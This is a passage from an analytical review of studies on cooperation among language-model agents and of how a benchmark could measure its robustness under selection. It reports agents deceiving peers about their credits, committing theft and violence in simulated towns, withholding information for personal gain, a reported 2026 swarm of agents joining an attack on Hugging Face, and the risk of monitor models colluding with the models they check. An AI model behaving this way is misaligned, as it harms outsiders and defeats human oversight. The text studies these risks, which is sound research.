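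The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to help is weaker. Yadav and colleagues classify it as unwilling because it scored 17% with automated requests. Yet in the ordinary game it scored 50% and answered 95% of requests, far more than a generally unwilling model should have. Perhaps it handles a few requests well but neglects many when the software requests everything at once.

To learn why agents withheld information, Yadav and colleagues read 8,807 private notes that the agents wrote before acting. They found explicit strategic reasons for withholding in the notes of weakly performing models, although they accept that such notes may justify a choice already made. The models' response to incentives is better evidence. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had withheld information, which suggests that they were considering their own earnings despite the instruction to serve the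 group. Explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the work.

The data don't support the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less. Across the eight models, the correlation between performance and a general ranking of capability was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

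Helping another agent would put the helper at a slight disadvantage under selection, because selection depends on relative scores. Suppose ten agents have finished ten tasks each. If one helps another finish an eleventh, the helper's share of all finished tasks falls from 10% to 9.9%. If shares determined which agents were copied, withholding information would give a model a small advantage, although it gains the model nothing in the original game.

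### Ten agents in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in a much less restricted setting. Ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, trading and voting. They must earn energy to stay alive, and they can also die if the others vote to remove them. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the tools allow all three.

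Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime totals come from a web page by the researchers' company, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
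| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |

Emergence AI ran each town several times, though it doesn't say exactly how many, and reports one representative run of each. The figures varied between runs, but the broad outcome for each town didn't. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models on this basis. News coverage has been less careful. Fortune (2026) described five simulations, and Donmez (2026) described stark differences among leading models.

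The crime totals are misleading even as a description of these runs, because they depend on how long the agents lived. All the Grok agents died within about four days, and all the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. Grok's 183 crimes in four days and Gemini's 683 in 15 both come to about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's low total is weak evidence of cooperation, because its agents did too little to stay alive.

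Claude's clean record doesn't rule out free-riding, because an agent can free-ride without stealing if it gets gifts by lying about its needs. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents told one another against their credit records. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which agents asked for help by claiming to have no credits while still holding some, the most in any town. The Gemini town, where everyone also survived, had three.

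### How mixed company changed behaviour

According to Emergence AI, Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. This claim rests on only three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents there. One of them, Kade, committed all three, two of which were thefts.

Akkil and colleagues describe the change as "normative drift", meaning that agents adopt the norms of those around them. But Kade might also have been retaliating or short of credits, and three violations by one agent in one run can't distinguish these possibilities. The change for Grok is much larger:

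| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Grok's rate fell by about 90%, which is better evidence than Claude's three violations that the other agents in a town affect a model's behavior. That evidence still comes from only three Grok agents, and agents running the same model could differ enormously. In the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the third committed only three. It isn't clear why this breakdown adds up to 237 when the company's total is 352.

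By contrast, dishonesty among Claude agents seems to have fallen in the mixed town. None of the 12 confirmed deceptions there came from a Claude agent. The two Claude agents would have been expected to commit between three and four if they had deceived others as often as those in the Claude town, so chance could explain some of the difference.

In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves. Deaths probably explain much of the levelling off, since Emergence AI reports that crime stopped rising when seven of the ten agents died. Both Claude agents were apparently among the three survivors, so at most one of the two main offenders could have survived.

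### Trade under scarcity

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how hard it was for agents to survive. The Yerkes-Dodson law, from psychology, holds that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a small grid, gathered food and could trade with or attack one another. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep, and died if it ran out.

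| Upkeep per turn | Completed trades | Attacks | Length of game in turns | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 1 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, with a peak at an upkeep of 5. That peak comes from a single run, and one cause of the fall at an upkeep of 7 is that the game lasted only 20 turns. Agents in that game completed about four trades per 100 actions, compared with fewer than two at an upkeep of 2, so trade per action was more common under severe scarcity than under mild scarcity.

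Trade also differs somewhat from cooperation in a social dilemma, because both sides can gain from an exchange immediately. An agent may therefore trade more when food is short without becoming more willing to make a sacrifice for someone else's benefit.

Agents had no offspring in these games, and no strategy carried over from one game to the next. Pasichnyk ran one other game in which agents could reproduce. Offspring inherited an average of their parents' attributes, such as strength and charisma, with random changes, but not their strategies. The same model made the decisions for every agent. Seventeen attempts at reproduction produced three offspring, far too few to show any trend across generations.

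This game had no attacks, compared with 76 in a survival game with the same upkeep. Pressure to reproduce may have reduced aggression, but the game also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions, including one for sending messages. One run of each version isn't enough to tell which change was responsible.

### Why deaths alone can't show a response

Each agent in Emergence World kept memories and a diary, so it could learn during its lifetime. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the agents had time to "evolve distinct personality traits", but evolution in Lewontin's sense also requires offspring that resemble their parents. The agents could vote to create new members, and the mixed town approved one, but no new agent appeared in any of the five towns.

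Deaths can still change a population's average. Suppose five agents give away 20% of what they have and five give 60%, for an average of 40%. If the five stingy agents die, the average rises to 60%. In the Price equation this counts as selection, because survival depended on generosity. But there are still only five generous agents, and the average can now rise further only if they change their behaviour.

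With inheritance, newcomers based on the survivors could fill the five empty places. Some newcomers might give 70%, and selection could then favour or eliminate them. Only repeated rounds of copying and selection can show whether generosity keeps growing, levels off or collapses when a more selfish variant appears.

The mixed town is similar to the example. Claude agents were two of the ten agents at the start and two of the three at the end, so their share rose only because other agents died. Their survival might mean that Claude would spread if successful agents were copied, or it might be chance. In the towns with a single model, deaths couldn't change the mix of models.

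Adding the missing step to Emergence World would take little work. Each dead agent's replacement could receive a rewritten version of a wealthy survivor's diary, with a neutral condition for comparison.

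## What a benchmark would need to measure to predict robustness

The experiments don't agree on which model cooperates best. In the Donor Game, Vallinder and Hughes found the order Claude, Gemini, GPT. In the Moran simulations by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini came first. Other designs produced yet other orders:

| Study | Game and measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Donor Game, final resources | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o |
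| Zúñiga Bolívar | Prisoner's Dilemma, balanced start, cooperative takeovers over three prompts | GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Prisoner's Dilemma, aggressive majority, fewest aggressive takeovers with the default prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Willis and colleagues | Public Goods Game, welfare as selfish players increase | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini close together |
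| Willis and colleagues | Collective Risk, welfare as selfish players increase | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
| Affonso | Ten dilemmas without selection, cooperation rate of each developer's best model | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 |
| *CoopEval* | Four dilemmas with contracts, payoffs | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a model that ranks first in at least one of these rows, so a benchmark built on only one row would probably mislead people who care about another.

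### Why GPT moved from last to first

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the reversal and suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its provider. But newer versions can't fully explain it, because the 2025 Moran experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same two models that differed so much in the Donor Game. From a balanced start without noise, cooperative strategies took over in 46% of GPT-4o's runs and 47% of Claude's, averaged over the three prompt styles. For the newer models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 56% and 45%.

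Changing the design therefore removed Claude's lead, and changing the versions put GPT ahead. Nearly all of GPT's lead comes from the Refine prompt, where GPT had 70% and Claude had 39%. Averaged over the other two prompts, the models are half a percentage point apart.

Several features of the design could have removed Claude's lead. In the Moran simulations, each pair plays 1,000 rounds, so a strategy like Tit-for-Tat is enough, and Tit-for-Tat is probably in every model's training data. In the Donor Game, by contrast, a donor has to judge a stranger from a short record.

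The prompts differ too. Vallinder and Hughes told agents to maximise their own resources and left the choice of strategy to the model, whereas the Moran prompts explicitly request cooperative strategies. A model that donates little by default but can write a good cooperative strategy on request would do badly in the Donor Game and well in the Moran simulations.

In the Donor Game, the model rewrites strategies each generation, so a small bias towards stinginess could build up over ten generations. This could not happen in the Moran design, which copies strategies exactly.

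Nobody has varied these features one at a time, but the group games show that changing the game alone can change how models rank on robustness. Willis and colleagues used the same three models, attitudes and procedure throughout, and Gemini went from most robust in the Public Goods Game to least robust in Collective Risk. To explain the GPT reversal, researchers could use the public code for both designs to run the old and new versions of both models through each, then swap the prompts.

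### A scale that works across games

A benchmark with several games needs a common scale, and the share of cooperative moves isn't a good one. In the Collective Risk game, all players earn 2 points if at least half of them contribute, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 more. Once half the group has contributed, each further contribution lowers the group's total by 1 point. A group of 64 earns 160 points if exactly 32 contribute but only 128 if everybody does.

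Willis and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring welfare efficiency, which runs from the worst possible total to the best. However, the worst total here is 33 points, when 31 players contribute and just miss the target. If nobody contributes, the total is 64, so universal defection scores (64 − 33) / (160 − 33), or 24%. Selection drove these groups to an efficiency of 23%, which is slightly worse than universal defection but could be mistaken for some remaining cooperation.

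It would be clearer to set universal defection at zero:

w = (W − W_D) / (W_best − W_D)

W is the group's total payoff, W_D is the total if everyone defects, and W_best is the highest possible total. On this scale, the groups of 64 score about −2%. In the Donor Game, where resources compound, the average share donated is a better measure than the final total.

### Ten measurements

Here w₁ is the score in the first generation and w_T the score in the last.

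| Measurement | Formula or procedure | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | w₁, before any selection | Crediting selection with generosity that was there from the start |
| Change beyond a neutral condition | w_T − w₁ under selection, minus w_T − w₁ with random survivors and parents | Mistaking mutation bias for a response to selection |
| Collapse | Share of runs that end below half of their own peak | An average that hides failed runs |
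| Defectors withstood | Largest share of defectors at which w is at least half of what it is without them | Cooperation that lasts only while nobody exploits it |
| Noise | w without errors, minus w with 10% of moves switched | Feuds that start with one mistake |
| Prompt wording | Lowest w over several prompts with the same meaning | A score that depends on one phrase |
| Group size | w in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 | Small-group results that don't scale |
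| Mixed models | w among copies of one model, minus w in groups shared with another | Cooperation that works only among copies |
| Unfamiliar games | w in a famous game, minus w in a new or disguised one | Recall of a textbook answer |
| Repeat tests | w for a new version, minus w for the old one in the same conditions | Scores that describe a model nobody uses any more |

The neutral condition should replace as many agents per generation as the selection condition does, because mutation bias grows with the number of rewrites.

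Researchers should define a collapse before they see the runs. A population that never cooperated has no peak to fall from, so GPT-4o's Donor Game runs wouldn't count as collapses. The benchmark must therefore also report how many runs end below some fixed level, such as w = 0.2. A small number of runs without a collapse is weak evidence of robustness. If the true rate of collapse is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, five runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 45%, and 23 such runs with a rate as high as 12%.

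#### Defectors and errors

Willis and colleagues have a good procedure for measuring robustness to defectors. For each mix of collective and selfish players, they draw strategies at random from the model's two sets, play the game and repeat this 200 times. In Collective Risk, welfare stayed high with up to about 60% selfish players for Claude, 55% for GPT and 50% for Gemini.

Each model wrote its own selfish players, and those written by Gemini often cooperate in the Public Goods Game. Gemini's high welfare in that game is reassuring if everyone uses Gemini, but it doesn't show that Gemini's collective strategies can cope with real exploiters. A benchmark should add the same defectors to every model's population, including one that always defects and some effective exploiters that other models wrote.

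The choice of outcome can reverse the conclusion about which model is more robust to noise. Zúñiga Bolívar measures how far the share of cooperative takeovers drops when moves can go wrong. Averaged over the three prompts, the drop is 13 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that the newer model copes better, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

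By contrast, noise raised aggressive takeovers by 12 points for the older Claude and by 17 for the newer one. The results differ by outcome because noise also moves runs between cooperative and neutral takeovers, which hardly differ in practice. The 5-point gap could also be chance, but it is a good reason for a benchmark to measure payoffs instead of counting takeovers by label. It should also test the same strategies with and without noise.

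#### Prompts and group size

Wording also affects games without selection. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models prefer equal splits when dividing money, but that changing the framing, for example by hiding the social context, can shift their choices.

Changing a prompt's wording can change models' scores without changing their ranking. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether models treat other models as though their welfare matters. In one test, they asked models to design experiments that might be bad for the model under study. The models built in more protections when the user called the work AI welfare research rather than safety research, but their order stayed largely the same. A benchmark should therefore report whether wording changes the order, which is mainly what someone choosing between two models needs,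 and how much each wording moves the scores, since someone setting a minimum standard needs the lowest score.

A benchmark would need to test group size in two versions, one with a fixed multiplier and one with a fixed return on each contribution. To hold the return at 0.5 in the Public Goods Game, the multiplier would have to be 2, 8, 32 and 128 in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Comparing the two versions would separate the difficulty of coordinating many players from the cost of contributing.

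Results from small groups can be very misleading about large ones. In the Common Pool Resource game, Gemini had good welfare in groups of 4 whatever the mix of players, but in groups of 64 it reached only 50% efficiency even when all the players were collective. Claude and GPT did much better in large groups made up entirely of collective players.

#### Other models and unfamiliar games

Tests with mixed models should report what each model earns, because a decent average can hide one model exploiting another. They should also run once with the models' names hidden and once with them visible. Cassel and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 decide whether to give resources to another agent, and sometimes gave that agent a false name. Claude shared 51% of the time when GPT-5.5 was labeled Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time when Opus 4.8 was labeled GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect, but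 the actual model didn't. A benchmark that hides names could therefore miss a bias that appears when agents can see them.

The Prose prompt, which doesn't name the game, partly tests whether a model relies on games it knows from its training data. From a balanced start without noise, it raised aggressive takeovers for all four of Zúñiga Bolívar's models:

| Model | Default prompt | Prose prompt |
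|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% |

With the default prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash performs as well as Claude and GPT, but with the Prose prompt it's the worst of the four models. One would expect this if some models rely on recognising the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the extra step of adapting a general plan to the game could also cause the difference.

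A program can easily generate new payoffs by drawing four random numbers and keeping them if they satisfy the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma, such as 9 for exploiting, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited. Changing the payoffs and the names of the moves makes it harder for a model to recall the standard answer, but the game's structure stays the same. A benchmark would therefore also need some games that its designers invented and haven't published.

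#### New versions

Testing a newer model under only one condition can miss a large change in behavior. With the default prompt, a balanced start and no noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely differed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when runs started with an aggressive majority, aggressive takeovers fell from 36% to 12% with the default prompt and rose from 50% to 59% with Refine.

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. Zúñiga Bolívar lists this as a threat to reproducibility and records exact version identifiers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Anthropic states that the model behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 will stay constant for its lifetime. A benchmark should record the identifier and date of every run and periodically repeat a small part of the test if the developer makes no such promise.

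### How many runs

Suppose that cooperation succeeds in 60% of one model's runs and 20% of another's. The first figure matches Claude's three successes in five Donor Game runs, and the second is an assumption. A benchmark should have a good chance of detecting a difference this large. The usual target is 80% power, which means that the test finds a real difference four times out of five. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs per model is:

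n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 60% and 20%, the average is 40%, and the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.632)² / 0.16 ≈ 22.3

That rounds up to 23 runs per model. At the 2024 price of $10.21 per run, 23 Claude runs would cost about $235. The same number would cost about $159 for GPT-4o and $2 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

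Twenty-three runs per model is close to the minimum. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and requires about 28. A benchmark that compares six models has 15 pairs, and a simple correction for 15 tests raises the number from 23 to 42. Smaller differences require many more runs. Telling 60% from 40% takes 97 runs per model, which costs about $990 for Claude.

The number of conditions affects the cost more than any of this. Two noise levels, three prompts, three group sizes, and runs with and without selection make 36 combinations. At 23 runs each, testing them all takes 828 runs and costs about $8,450 for one model at the 2024 Claude price. Changing one thing at a time from a standard setting needs only seven conditions and costs about $1,640. The cheaper plan can't detect harmful interactions, such as a prompt that causes trouble only when there is noise, so it would be sensible to add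 a few of the combinations that seem most dangerous.

### Why agents don't count as separate observations

Five Donor Game runs contain 60 agents per generation, but agents in the same run are not independent. They react to one another, and after the first generation their strategies share an origin. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treat the run as their main unit of analysis, although their experiment produced 1,751 different prompts.

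A standard formula shows how much this similarity reduces the information the agents provide. N agents in groups of m carry as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent agents, where r is the correlation between members of the same group. With 60 agents in groups of 12 and a correlation of 0.8, that's about 6. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but agents with the same ancestors and partners could easily be this similar.

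When a model writes its strategies in advance, a benchmark needs to sample several libraries from that model, because all runs from one library draw on the same text. Suppose that aggression takes over in 14% of runs on average, and that this rate varies between libraries with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the model's average rate is then about 5.2 points with 500 runs from one library, and about 2.2 points with 50 runs from each of ten libraries.

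The 5 points are an assumption. Five libraries per model would give a rough estimate of the real variation, which the benchmark's designers could use to decide how many libraries they need.

### Predictive validity

More runs make a score more precise, but they can't show that it predicts anything. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast an outcome it didn't measure. For a cooperation benchmark, this means that how models rank in the test's games has to forecast how they rank in games held out from it.

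To check this, researchers would score n models on the benchmark, fix the ranking, and only then run the held-out games. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and about 0 if one gives no information about the other.

None of the selection experiments has held back games for such a test, but the payoffs published in *CoopEval* allow a rough test of whether model rankings hold across its mechanisms. The six models' payoff ranking with repetition has a correlation of 0.83 with their rankings under both mediators and contracts, but −0.71 with their ranking under the simpler reputation system. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash came first and second with repetition but last and second to last with that reputation system.

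Someone who used repeated games to choose a model for a marketplace of strangers would therefore have chosen badly. The evidence is weak, since there are only six entries, two of which are the same model with and without reasoning. A correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Still, the evidence doesn't support the idea that a model good at one kind of reciprocity will be good at another.

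In the four-player behaviour tests by Willis and colleagues, the models' cooperation rankings were more consistent across games for collective strategies than for selfish ones. GPT's collective strategies cooperated most, Claude's came next and Gemini's cooperated least in both Collective Risk and the Common Pool Resource game. In the Public Goods Game, GPT and Claude were practically tied, with Gemini again last. Among the selfish strategies, Gemini's cooperated most in the Public Goods Game and least in the Common Pool Resource game. A model's interpretation of a request to be cooperative may carry over between games better than its interpretation of a request to be selfish, but three models are too few to tell.

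A study would need about 20 models to detect a correlation of 0.6 with 80% power, which is feasible, since Affonso tested 25. It would also have to measure the benchmark's reliability by correlating two batches of runs from the same game. If that correlation is only 0.5, and the held-out game is equally unreliable, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two games will show up as about 0.4. A low correlation between the games could then mean either that cooperation doesn't carry over or that there were too few runs.

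The benchmark should also predict the held-out ranking better than a simpler measure, such as a model's cooperation rate in one short game. If it doesn't, there is little reason to run ten generations of selection.

Chen, Hansen and Lu's *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* makes the closest claim of an effect beyond the test games. It proposes estimating a model's preferences from economic games and retraining the model to change them. It reports that a proof of concept changed a leading model's measured preferences and also improved its safety behaviour outside the original setting. This suggests that what games measure can matter elsewhere. But changing one model doesn't show that the games can rank many, and the retraining could have affected behaviour in the games and the safety tests separately.

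### What existing evaluations cover

Multi-agent tests are still rare on public leaderboards. In April 2026, *CoopEval* reviewed hundreds of benchmarks on three leaderboard sites and found only two kinds that concern multi-agent systems, Vending-Bench and some tests of financial knowledge. Vallinder and Hughes complained in 2024 that evaluations by METR, an independent testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute didn't cover interactions between agents over time.

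Developers sometimes test groups of agents. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an experiment with a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team, in which agents had different roles and a common goal. The groups found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. This supports testing groups directly, but the experiment measured how agents behave when working together on a task, not what happens when successful agents are copied.

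The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly concludes from real events that individually safe agents often aren't safe as a group. If so, a developer can't replace population tests with more thorough tests of one agent.

### When cooperation is the problem

A model inclined to help its peers would score high in a donation game, but the same inclination can be harmful elsewhere. Companies often use one model to check another's work, and this fails if the two cooperate against the people in charge. In 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cassel and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers" and risked their own task scores to benefit others.

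Cassel and colleagues studied a possible source of this inclination. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake, and they looked for behaviour consistent with it in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed such behaviour most often, 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other four models. Results varied widely between settings. Grok 4.3 was second to last overall but first in two of the seven, including one where helping meant giving up its own computing jobs.

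Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has established an empirical link between welfare regard and collusion in current models, so the 38% should not be read as a measure of how likely Claude is to collude. They also can't tell whether concern for the other model caused the behaviour, and they point out that the Hugging Face agents may have thought of the whole swarm as themselves. Failing to cooperate can also be dangerous, for example when conflicts between agents escalate.

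A benchmark can deal with this by testing whether cooperation is selective. Each game would have a twin in which cooperation hurts somebody outside the group. In a harmful version of the Donor Game, a donor would still give up 1 unit for the recipient to get 2, but an outsider would lose 3. The players still gain from cooperating, while the total falls by 2 units per unit given. Selectivity is then the average donation in the ordinary game minus the average donation in the harmful one:

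| | Ordinary game | Harmful game | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

A leaderboard of cooperation would rank Model A first, but most people would rather deploy Model B. The benchmark should also run the harmful game for several generations, because the players who collude earn the most and selection will favour them. Model B's collusion rate might rise from 10% to 70%.

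Harm to outsiders is hard to test because the outsiders are often missing from the model's input. When two agents agree on a price, for example, their input may cover only the sellers, who both benefit, and not the buyers. A test prompt has to mention the buyers for the model to take them into account, but this makes the test easier than real life. A benchmark could vary how clearly the prompt describes the harm and report how clear the description has to be to affect the model's choices.

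A benchmark should also test monitoring by comparing how often a model reports misconduct by its own family and by others, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for the welfare of models from their own family. There's no firm evidence yet that this bias extends to monitoring. Claude showed such a bias in one of the monitoring tests by Cassel and colleagues, but the result didn't replicate.

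### Whether deployed systems face selection at all

Such a benchmark would be of little use if deployed AI systems hardly evolve. In *PNAS* in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI capable of evolving could cause a new major transition in evolution. Maarten Boudry responded that such AI is "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat. Müller and colleagues replied that the threat is too grave to leave to intuition. Pilgrim and colleagues cite this exchange and think the debate has been largely abstract. They offer their arithmetic market as evidence that selection can change AI agents without anyone intending it.

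The comparison with domestic animals is a serious objection to reading too much into these experiments. Farm animals evolve, but people decide which ones breed, and they don't usually choose the ones that attack them. AI developers also choose which models to release, and companies can withdraw an agent that behaves badly. The arithmetic market had no such supervision, so it shows that selection works when somebody builds it in, but it doesn't show how common selection is elsewhere.

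However, domestication serves the owner and may not benefit anyone else. People have bred dogs to guard property, for example, which doesn't help strangers. Vallinder and Hughes expect users and companies to favour agents that do their assigned task well, but in a social dilemma, the agent that does best for its owner may be the one that exploits other people's agents. Human control over selection therefore doesn't remove the problem when each person controls only their own agent. A developer, regulator or platform would have to select for the interests of the whole group.

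A platform that hosts many agents could measure how strong this selection is in practice by recording how cooperative each agent is, which ones users drop and which ones they copy. Suppose that 4% of users replace their agent each month, and that the agents they copy are 10 percentage points less cooperative than those they drop. Cooperation would then fall by 0.4 points a month, or about 5 points a year. In the Donor Game, which replaces half the agents each generation, the same 10-point gap would change cooperation by 5 points per generation. Ten generations would therefore correspond to about ten years on this platform, by which time developers would have replaced the models many times.

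With numbers like these, a model's starting level and its behaviour after updates would matter much more than its response to selection. If an automated system replaced a fifth of the agents every day, the same gap would move cooperation by 2 points a day, and a ten-generation experiment would cover less than a month.
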